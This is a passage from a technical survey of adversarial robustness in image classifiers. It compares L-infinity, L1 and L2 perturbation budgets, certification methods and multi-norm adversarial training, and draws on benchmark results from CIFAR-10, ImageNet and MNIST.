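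Fawzi and colleagues called the comparison unfair because this L2 ball reaches the cube's corners. They proposed matching the two by volume, which raises the cap to about 0.3. They thought the cube might well prevent the class change even then, and that L-infinity was probably the better choice for these digits.

Distances that Goodfellow published in 2018 make it possible to check. They come from the closest pairs of MNIST images with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. For comparison, Goodfellow added uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4:

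| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair by L1, a 7 and a 9 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest pair by L2, a 4 and a 9 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest pair by L-infinity, a 4 and a 9 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| Noise that leaves a 4 as a 4 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The harmless noise is larger than any of these class changes in L1 and L2, but smaller than all of them in L-infinity. An L2 ball with the same volume as a cube of radius 0.3 has a radius of about 4.1. A ball of that size around some digits contains a digit of another class, since the closest such pair is only 2.83 apart. The cube contains no digit of another class, because the nearest is 0.76 away in L-infinity. The cube is therefore better by the criterion that Fawzi and colleagues proposed, at least among images in the collection. An attacker can also draw new images, and some of those may change class within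 a smaller distance. Goodfellow cautioned that L1 can do better in other examples than it does here, and meant the table mainly as an argument against L2.

The cube keeps classes apart only when changing one class into another requires a large change to at least one pixel, as with ink on paper. It loses this advantage on the faint sports-ball pictures that Fawzi and colleagues built, where many small changes, each less than 0.11, are enough.

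A difference of 0.11 is 28 brightness levels, or three and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For the same example to work with a cube of radius 8/255, the objects would have to differ by at most eight levels at every pixel. Fog or deep shadow can lower contrast that much, although such pictures are presumably rare in the standard datasets. The example disproves the general claim that changes within a cube never alter an image's class, but it does not settle whether the claim holds for ordinary photographs at the usual radii.

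Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the L-infinity norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". They objected that it assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to an equal change in every pixel, although a viewer would notice the second far more. This is a serious fault in a measure of visibility, but it matters less for copying labels, because the budget has to be safe even when every pixel changes by the full amount, and lesser changes are then usually safe too.

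One of their experiments, run for another purpose, suggests an advantage for limiting the change to each pixel value. They trained one linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. They needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to get 99 percent of the test digits misclassified. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, and the altered digits looked equally distorted. An L2 budget would therefore have to grow with the resolution to allow the same visible change, while an L-infinity budget could stay the same.

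### A game that is easy to repeat

The cube also makes attacks cheap. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, described the fast gradient sign method as a "cheap, closed form attack". For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, this single step is the worst possible attack. With labels $y$ of −1 or 1, a perturbation in the cube can lower the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Training against every image in the cube therefore amounts to minimising the average of

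$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big),$$

with no search at all. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the step with a budget of 0.25 to a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent.

The step is also far better than random sampling at finding weaknesses in neural networks. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4 percent of images attacked this way, and adversarial training with the same attack cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. Training on random points of the cube left it at 90.4 percent, and training on random corners, where every pixel moves by the full budget in a random direction, left it at 86.2 percent. Random changes mostly cancel out when a network adds up its weighted inputs, so they seldom resemble what an attacker would choose.

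This argument also applies to the L2 ball, where the step along the scaled gradient is equally simple. The cube is more convenient for multi-step attacks, which have to return to the allowed set after each step. Pixel values also have a fixed valid range, and the part of the cube within that range is a box, so the attacker only has to clip each value to its own interval.

In the 2015 talk, Goodfellow recommended a simple benchmark: fix the budget, attack every test image with the gradient sign step, and report the error rate together with the budget. The alternative was to search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image and report the average size. Goodfellow thought this would take a lot of computation, be hard to reproduce, and make it difficult to guarantee that the classifier's answers were mistakes. Benchmarks still fix the budget, but they need a stronger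 attack, such as AutoAttack, because networks trained on the one-step attack resisted it but were still fooled by attacks that used more computation.

By 2018 Goodfellow was presenting the norm ball as a formal game. Its rules fix the threat model, who moves first and the penalty for each mistake, so researchers who adopt the same rules can compare results directly. The game is simple, but defenders had found it extremely hard to win. Goodfellow called it "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. In the same talk he warned that the game is a tool for basic research and doesn't model real attacks.

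### A decade of scores

Shared rules have produced a long series of comparable results. In July 2026, Bunzel compared RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The last column gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images between a robust model and an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture:

| Test | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary training |
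|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images in both CIFAR-10 tests, which use a cube of radius 8/255 and an L2 ball of radius 0.5. The average drop in accuracy is about twice as large for the cube, which Bunzel attributes to the L2 budget being a weaker threat. The two tests also cover different collections of models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shapes themselves.

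The CIFAR-10 leader for the cube is MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a 2024 network with a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. None of the 98 models is newer than 2024, so the top score had stood for some time when Bunzel compared them.

On ImageNet the best robust accuracies are around 60 percent. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists RobustBench models running from 38.1 percent for a 2020 network to 58.9 percent for MeanSparse Swin-L, from 2024. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.5 to 78.8 percent between those two models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 62.3 percent for Swin-L and 60.1 percent for ConvNeXt-L under AutoAttack at 4/255. The figures in the two tables differ by more than the gap between first and second place in either, so the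 order at the top is uncertain.

Changing the perturbation set would break these series, which is a reason to keep reporting results for the cube even if evaluators add other sets. The best models still fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and about two fifths of ImageNet images, so the test also leaves much room for improvement. Salvatore and colleagues write that after a decade of work networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". But long use doesn't make a test valid, and by 2018 Goodfellow was disappointed that the best results came from optimising the test score directly. A rising score may therefore partly reflect better preparation for this test.

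### Why failing a small test matters

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm balls as a minimal requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses. The logic is simple for an attacker who can do everything in the cube and more. If a perturbation set $\Delta$ lies inside a larger set $\Delta'$, every attack that works in $\Delta$ is also available in $\Delta'$, so

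$$\text{robust accuracy under }\Delta'\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy under }\Delta .$$

The CIFAR-10 leader's 75.28 percent is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy under any threat model that contains the cube. The bound applies to an attacker who uploads an edited file and can change each pixel value by more than eight levels, and to one who can choose between the cube and other balls.

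The inequality doesn't apply to every realistic attack. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign can make much larger changes than the cube allows, but can't set each pixel value separately. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a classifier could fail on the cube yet withstand every sticker. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that norm balls are too weak, because real attackers may go outside them, and also too strong, because attacks inside them can require complete control of the input.

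A high score on the cube also does not guarantee robustness outside it. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do well both on the norm ball and on inputs that are harder to score, but found that defences did not generalise beyond the ball. Mangal and colleagues, however, cite studies in which norm-ball robustness improved other kinds of robustness. Both findings can be right, because protection can carry over in part, as it did from the cube to the L2 ball in experiments by Araujo and colleagues.

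Mangal and colleagues also argue that norm balls suit proofs better than looser ideas of similarity do. No formula captures whether two pictures mean the same thing. If a second network is used to measure similarity, an attacker could fool it and the classifier together, so a proof that relied on it would be unsound. This objection is strong against proofs based on learned similarity, but weaker against tests that use learned similarity to generate attacks, because people can inspect the resulting images.

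Methods developed for norm balls can also help with image changes that no ball in pixel space describes. Rotating a picture by a few degrees may change many pixel values greatly, but the angle alone describes the whole change. Researchers can limit the angle to an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball, and adapt the same methods to it.

### What it costs to prove robustness on the cube

A proof of robustness remains valid whatever attacks people invent later. Mangal and colleagues show that certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds for the whole distribution from which the images come, so a figure from a finite test set carries the usual sampling error. Their theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least twice the budget apart, and that the true label stays the same within the budget around each image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, twice the budget is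 0.063, well below 0.27, the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues found between differently labelled images in their sample. The second assumption is harder to check because it concerns images that nobody has collected.

The cube is especially well suited to interval bound propagation, a common method of proof. The cube confines each input value to an interval, and from these a verifier can calculate an interval for every unit, layer by layer, up to the final scores. In the first layer, the interval for each weighted sum is exact.

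The intervals become too wide in later layers because they are calculated as if units varied independently. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each vary by 0.1, and a layer calculates $u=x_1+x_2$ and $v=x_1-x_2$. Then $u$ and $v$ can each vary by 0.2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a variation of 0.4, but $u+v$ is $2x_1$, which can vary by only 0.2. These errors accumulate, so a robust network may fail to be certified.

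Exact verification avoids the slack but takes too long for most uses. The problem is NP-complete for general networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Mangal and colleagues report that, on a small adversarially trained network, leading verifiers could need up to five minutes per image to finish on as many as 80 percent of cases. They recommend training networks for certification from the start, so that fast but approximate bounds become tight enough to use. L2 was harder still for verifiers applied after training, none of which had achieved more than trivial results on adversarially trained networks of comparable size. The main verification competition tested only the cube.

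Randomized smoothing reverses this advantage. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the majority answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation with L2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The method uses only the classifier's answers, so it works with networks too large for other verifiers. Its guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty, and the sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically test it on 1 percent of ImageNet's validation images.

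An L2 guarantee of radius $r$ covers a cube of radius $r/\sqrt d$, the largest that fits inside the ball. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a cube of radius only 2.3/255. On ImageNet, the same L2 radius covers a cube with a radius of about a third of one brightness level, which contains no 8-bit image except the original. Covering the usual cubes would take an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet.

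No other conversion can guarantee a larger cube from vote shares alone. Suppose the underlying classifier adds up all the pixel values and gives one answer below some threshold and another above it. Gaussian noise typically changes the sum by $\sigma\sqrt d$, because random changes partly cancel, while an attacker who raises every value by $\varepsilon$ changes it by $\varepsilon d$. The majority answer can therefore flip as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt d$, which is exactly the radius that the conversion gives. The network could behave like this classifier and produce the same vote shares, so any guarantee based only on those shares must hold for this classifier too.

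More noise enlarges the guarantee but soon destroys the image. Even if the winning class gets 99 percent of the votes, covering the CIFAR-10 cube of radius 8/255 requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, on pixel values that range from 0 to 1. The ImageNet cube of radius 4/255 requires 2.6. Other kinds of noise have the same problem if they are drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value, because the sum of thousands of such changes is close to Gaussian. In 2020, Blum and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues separately proved such limits. The limits don't apply to interval propagation, because it uses the network's weights as well as its outputs.

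## The case for testing several norms together

A network that does well on the cube can still do very badly against L1 attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein tested a large CIFAR-10 network that had 65.6 percent robust accuracy on the cube of radius 8/255, a very good score at the time. Against L1 attacks with the usual radius of 12, its robust accuracy was 8.1 percent. An attacker who can edit an image file has no reason to stay within the shape that the defender trained against, so some researchers want evaluations to cover several balls.

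### How far robustness carries over

Croce and Hein also trained a smaller network (ResNet-18) from scratch on CIFAR-10 against one ball at a time. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly at the usual budgets. The last column is union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks from all three balls.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
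|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

All three versions hold up fairly well against L2 attacks. Training against the cube does very little against L1 attacks, and training against L1 gives less than half the robustness on the cube that training against the cube does. On ImageNet, even the L2 protection is unreliable. Of four networks trained against the cube, two ResNet-50s kept 16 and 18 percent accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, while two vision transformers kept 40 and 45 percent. None of the four kept more than 3.1 percent against L1 attacks with a budget of 255.

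These comparisons use one radius per norm, and the gaps would differ at other radii. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) had already tried to avoid this problem by testing a range of budgets. For *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, they trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and used 32 attacks of five types: one for each of the three norms, an elastic deformation that shifts pixels, and an attack on the numbers that JPEG compression produces. Budgets doubled at each step, from 1 to 32 brightness levels for L-infinity.

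Kang and colleagues chose the range of budgets for each attack by two rules. Training against the smallest budget should barely reduce accuracy on unmodified images, and the largest should either greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks or change the image enough to confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

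Training for robustness to one type of attack sometimes reduced robustness to the others. Training against large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy under large deformations but reduced it under all four other types. Compared with training against the cube, training against L2 balls gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under everything else. But the L2 balls in that comparison were large. The ball paired with a cube whose half-width was one brightness level had a radius of 1.18, and nearly all of that cube's points are about 0.88 from the centre. Training against the ball therefore covered almost all of the cube's volume, though not its corners.

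Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, also tested ten RobustBench models trained against the cube and found that robust accuracy fell by 23.5 points on average when measured against the worst of the three norms. That would leave about 40 percent, far above the single digits that Croce and Hein measured. Talluri used L1 budgets of at most 10 and an older L1 attack than AutoAttack's, so the true drop is probably larger. The abstract also describes the 23.5 points differently, as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, so the paper is better evidence that robust accuracy falls than of how much it falls.

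### A task that no classifier can solve for both norms

Poor transfer might only mean that each network trained against the wrong attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data the conflict is unavoidable. Their data have two equally likely labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak features $x_1,\dots,x_d$:

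$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_i\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature equals the label with probability $p_0$. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its mean is shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $p_0=0.95$, $\alpha=2$ and 3,072 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.036. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 51 percent of the time, but the sum of all of them has the right sign 97.7 percent of the time.

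The theorem gives the L-infinity attacker a budget of $2\eta$, here 0.072, and the L1 attacker a budget of 2. The accuracies of three simple classifiers show the difficulty:

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| Always answer 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An L-infinity attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.072 can't turn a strong feature of 1 into −1, but an L1 attacker can do it by using the whole budget of 2 on that feature. The same L1 change hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 111, whereas the L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.072 and reverse the direction in which they all lean.

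Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help, because the two attacks can give examples with opposite labels the same distribution. If the L-infinity attacker lowers every weak feature of an example with label 1 by $2\eta$, the strong feature still equals 1 with probability 0.95, and the weak features now average $-\eta$. If the L1 attacker flips the sign of the strong feature in an example with label −1, that feature now equals 1 with probability 0.95, and the weak features still average $-\eta$.

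The two altered examples have the same distribution but different labels. If a classifier answers 1 on a share $q$ of such examples, it is right on a share $q$ of those labeled 1 and $1-q$ of the others, which averages one half. Swapping the two labels gives a second pair with the same property. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can therefore do better than a constant answer, which is right half the time. Tramèr and Boneh call two such sets of changes mutually exclusive perturbations.

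The proof depends on the data having only one strong feature. With eleven independent strong features, an L1 budget of 2 could flip only one, and a majority vote would resist both attackers. Objects in photographs usually cover many pixels, and neighbouring pixels are related, so a classifier may have several strong features to use. Nobody has shown that real images force a choice between the two norms as this data does. The multi-norm networks described below reach union accuracies above 40 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10 percent. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but they suggest that current networks learn superficial statistics that resemble that distribution in some ways.

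### The cost on real images

Tramèr and Boneh measured this conflict on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 7.84 for L1. A network trained only against L-infinity attacks had 71.0 percent accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against L1 attacks had 66.2 percent under those. If training against both norms did not reduce robustness to either, a single network could reach a union accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks) of 66.2 percent. The best network reached 61.1 percent, about five points lower. The network trained only against L-infinity had a union accuracy of 16.4 percent, while the one trained only against L1 was just eight points below the best.

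Training against several norms at once reduced robustness much more on MNIST. At budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, networks trained against a single norm resisted it well, but networks trained against all three had union accuracies of only about 50 percent. They also looked more robust than they were, because gradient-based attacks missed many of their weaknesses.

Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. Networks trained against the cube learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which makes a black pixel useless to an attacker who can't raise it past that level. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels well past 0.3 and so affect the answer. But a gradient only measures the effect of a very small change, and a very small change to a black pixel has no effect. The gradient therefore doesn't show that a larger change would work, a problem researchers call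 gradient masking.

Attacks that use only the classifier's answers, and so don't need gradients, exposed the cube-trained network's weakness. It had about 91 percent accuracy on the cube, but its union accuracy was 6.8 percent once Tramèr and Boneh included these attacks. Training against all three norms didn't fix the problem, because the L1 and L2 attacks used in training also relied on gradients. Training could lower the loss by making those attacks fail without making the networks robust. An evaluation that adds a norm therefore also has to add an attack that works well for that norm, or the extra score may mean little.

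### What two balls guarantee about a third

Covering more norms doesn't always require training against all of them. Croce and Hein asked how much L2 robustness follows if a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout both the cube and the cross-polytope (the L1 ball).

If nothing else is known about the classifier, the guarantee covers only L2 balls that fit inside the union of the two shapes. To leave both, a perturbation must change some value by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$, and its changes must sum to more than $\varepsilon_1$. The shortest way to reach these limits is to change one value by $\varepsilon_\infty$ and spread the rest of the L1 budget evenly over all the others. The largest L2 ball inside the union therefore has radius

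$$r_{\text{union}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

For CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 and 12, this is $\sqrt{0.0010+0.0466}$, or about 0.22. The perturbation changes one value by eight brightness levels and each of the others by about one. The guarantee covers less than half of the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

A linear classifier, also called affine when its score includes a constant, gives a stronger guarantee because its boundary is flat. If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every point on the line between them. A guarantee for the cube and the cross-polytope therefore extends to every point on a line from one to the other. Together these points form the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. The largest L2 ball inside it has radius

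$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-a+a^2}},$$

where $a$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. Here that ratio is 382.5, so $a$ is 0.5 and the radius is $12/\sqrt{382.25}$, or about 0.61, which is why an affine classifier needs no separate L2 training at the usual budgets. With ImageNet budgets of 4/255 and 255, the radius is about 0.66 for the union and almost exactly 2 for the hull, which matches the usual L2 budget there.

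The larger radius no longer holds if a deep network's decision boundary bends into the dents between the two balls. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. Such a network is affine within each of many small regions, but its boundary can change direction where two regions meet. The larger radius is guaranteed if the region around an image contains both balls and neither ball crosses the decision boundary. Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes the region edges and the decision boundary away from the training images. Their method produced the first networks with useful robustness proofs for L1, L2 and L-infinity together, but it works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

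Attacks suggest that larger networks nearly follow the affine rule. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who can add a scaled-down L1 perturbation to a scaled-down L-infinity one, and so can reach exactly the points of the hull. This attack reduced the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. But they also found that the rule can fail badly, because in some settings of their artificial data a non-linear classifier can resist both balls but no classifier can resist the mixtures.

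Croce and Hein used the hull result to design E-AT, a training method that needs less computation. It attacks each batch of training images with either L1 or L-infinity, never L2. The resulting ResNet-18 had 66.4 percent accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 68.7 percent for the network trained on L2 alone. They also examined a method that runs all three attacks on each image and trains on the most damaging result, which was almost never the L2 one.

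### Average and worst-case scores

An evaluator with several robust accuracies can average them or report the union. For any network,

$$\text{union accuracy}\ \le\ \text{lowest single accuracy}\ \le\ \text{average accuracy}.$$

An average over norms can hide a near-total failure. The ResNet-18 trained against the cube averages 38.0 percent accuracy over the three norms, but its accuracy falls to 6.3 percent when the attacker can choose the norm. The average also depends on which norms the evaluator includes. It would be 27.2 percent over L-infinity and L1 alone, so adding the easier L2 test raises it by almost eleven points. When the attacker can choose from a union of sets, adding another set can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

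Average accuracy and union accuracy can rank methods differently. In Croce and Hein's comparison, SAT, which trains each batch against one randomly chosen norm, had an average accuracy of 54.2 percent and a union accuracy of 40.4 percent. MAX, which trains on the most damaging of the three attacks, had a lower average of 53.4 percent but a higher union accuracy of 44.0 percent.

Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows a trade-off between norms most clearly, but for security they prefer the worst case, or union, because a real attacker picks whatever works. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the best network scored 64.1 percent on average and 61.1 percent on the union. The small gap means that most images were robust either to both norms or to neither. The union score is often close to the lowest single-norm accuracy, so readers learn little from it about the other norms. Reporting the separate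 accuracies next to it solves this and requires no further attacks.

### Training against several norms

Several methods now train one network against all three balls. The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. AVG trains on attacks from all three norms together. *RAMP* uses L1 and L-infinity attacks and adds a penalty when the network's outputs on the two altered versions of an image differ. It also mixes in updates from ordinary training to preserve accuracy on unaltered images.

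| Method | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

All four multi-norm training methods produce networks with about twice the union accuracy of the best network trained against a single norm. Their accuracy under L-infinity attacks is two to seven points lower than with training on the cube alone. RAMP's lead over MAX is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The methods differ more in computing time. One pass through the training images took 151 seconds with cube attacks alone, 160 with E-AT and 466 with MAX, and RAMP's time falls between those of E-AT and MAX.

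Developers can also adapt an existing network to several norms. *RAMP* describes three further passes of training on the large network from the start of this section, which raised its L1 accuracy from about 8 to 57.9 percent and gave it a union accuracy of 53.3 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 91 percent, but robust accuracy on the cube fell by about eleven points, so the network would look much worse on a leaderboard that tests only the cube.

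On ImageNet, RAMP's best union accuracy was 29.1 percent. The same network had about 42 percent robust accuracy on the cube before the conversion, so resisting attacks in all three norms is still considerably harder than resisting attacks in one.

Which attacks a method can leave out of training depends on the budgets. If the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.5 to 1.5, well beyond the hull's radius of 0.61, training on L1 and L-infinity alone should no longer be enough. E-AT's union accuracy was indeed only 25.5 percent in that setting, compared with 35.6 percent for MAX. RAMP reached 37.1 percent, but only after its designers changed the pair of norms it trains on. *S2O* reports a higher union accuracy at the same budgets from adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

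Researchers still pair the two extreme norms, L1 and L-infinity. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares training algorithms on networks subjected to alternating L1 and L-infinity attacks. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) started with two networks, one trained against each norm, and built a continuous path of intermediate networks between them. Networks near each end were most robust to attacks in the norm used there, and L2 robustness peaked in between.

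Zhang and Wang then combined parts of four networks from this path, with a component that chooses which part processes each image. They used only networks whose worst single-norm accuracy was within two points of the best on the path, because an attacker might steer an image to a part that is weak against the attack. The combined network improved union accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-100 was still only 19.7 percent, which is an upper limit on its union accuracy there.

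### Networks also specialise in one budget

Testing several norms at one budget each leaves another gap. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against cubes of different sizes and tested each network on all of them. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training budget | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
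|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

The network trained at the tested budget does best in every column except 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.2 points. Hou and Liu describe this pattern as overfitting to a budget.

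The pattern differs from the conflict between norms because the larger cubes contain the smaller ones, so a network that resists every perturbation in the largest cube also resists those in the smaller cubes. But training for the larger cube reduces accuracy on unaltered images by eleven points, and an image the network already misclassifies counts as an error at every budget. As a result, the network trained for 8/255 is 6.5 points less accurate at 1/255 than the one trained for 1/255.

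Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals to match. On CIFAR-10 it beat the specialists at all four attack budgets, with 45.2 percent accuracy at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a larger network of this kind reached only 21.8 percent at 8/255, against 39.6 for the specialist. A defender doesn't know a real attacker's budget, so the network also has to work when the stated budget is wrong, and Hou and Liu report that its robustness does transfer in that case. Their main tests used a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

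### Is the longer list still arbitrary?

A critic can object that three balls are as arbitrary as one. Together they still leave out rotations, colour changes and stickers, and an attacker can combine changes that an evaluator tests separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy fell from 65.7 percent when the attacker could use only one of the two types on each image to 56.0 percent when the attacker could mix them.

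A norm-based defence can leave a network highly vulnerable to colour changes. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) tested a RAMP network on CIFAR-100 and found 25.5 percent accuracy under an L-infinity attack but only 2.9 percent under an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture. Another method for training against several attacks had the opposite weakness, with 30.3 percent accuracy under the colour attack and 4.7 percent under L-infinity.

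Supporters of the union can reply that L1 and L-infinity are less arbitrary than they look. For affine classifiers, the hull result gives a guarantee for every norm between them, including untested ones. Kang and colleagues accept that no set of perturbation types covers everything, and recommend testing diverse types and sizes as a first step. Adding more types also makes the test stricter.

Multi-norm training also gives some protection against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks that none of them had been trained against, including changes to a few pixels, patches, artificial fog and elastic deformation. A network trained against the cube withstood all eight on 2.0 percent of images, compared with 15.9 percent for an E-AT network. A network trained with a learned measure of visual difference reached 8.0 percent, but it used a different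 architecture.

Most of E-AT's advantage over cube training came from a few of the attacks. Its accuracy was 39.5 percent when the attacker could change only a few pixels, compared with 7.3 percent for cube training, and 38.7 percent against the JPEG attack, compared with 5.1 percent. It also did better against patches and coloured frames. It did slightly worse than the network trained only on the cube against fog, snow, elastic deformation and a type of patterned noise.

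## The case for measuring difference as people see it

Adding more balls still only describes changes to pixel values, and people do not see an image one value at a time. Some researchers therefore want to define the allowed set by human judgment. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) distinguish two such sets in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The narrower set contains every image that people cannot tell from the original, while the wider one contains every image that people would still give the same label, which can include a photograph with an obvious sticker on it.

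Pixel norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a norm counts all pixels equally, although people depend more on edges and on the parts of a picture that draw the eye. A slight rotation has a large norm even though it is nearly invisible, and erasing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small.

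### When people notice a change

If some norm matched human vision, all barely noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) with 68 people recruited online. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when it became barely noticeable.

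Sen and colleagues changed each photograph in ten ways. Two of the changes came from attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier. The other eight moved every affected value by the same number of brightness levels towards mid-grey, in patterns ranging from a single red value to the whole picture. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers dropped the 26 people who responded too early or too late on any of them.

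The sizes at which the remaining 42 people noticed a change were far from equal. The table gives medians in brightness levels:

| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a small norm | Noticed at a large norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | One-step gradient attack: 1,068,581 |
| L2 | Macaw | Multi-step gradient attack: 1,049 | Every value shifted: 4,402 |
| L-infinity | Cat | Square of 101 × 101 pixels: 12 | Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels: 35 |

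These comparisons rule out three norms, but there are infinitely many others. To test them all at once, Sen and colleagues used the fact that if $s$ values each change by $a$, then

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two changes that affect the same number of values should therefore become visible at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37, a difference that no choice of $p$ can explain.

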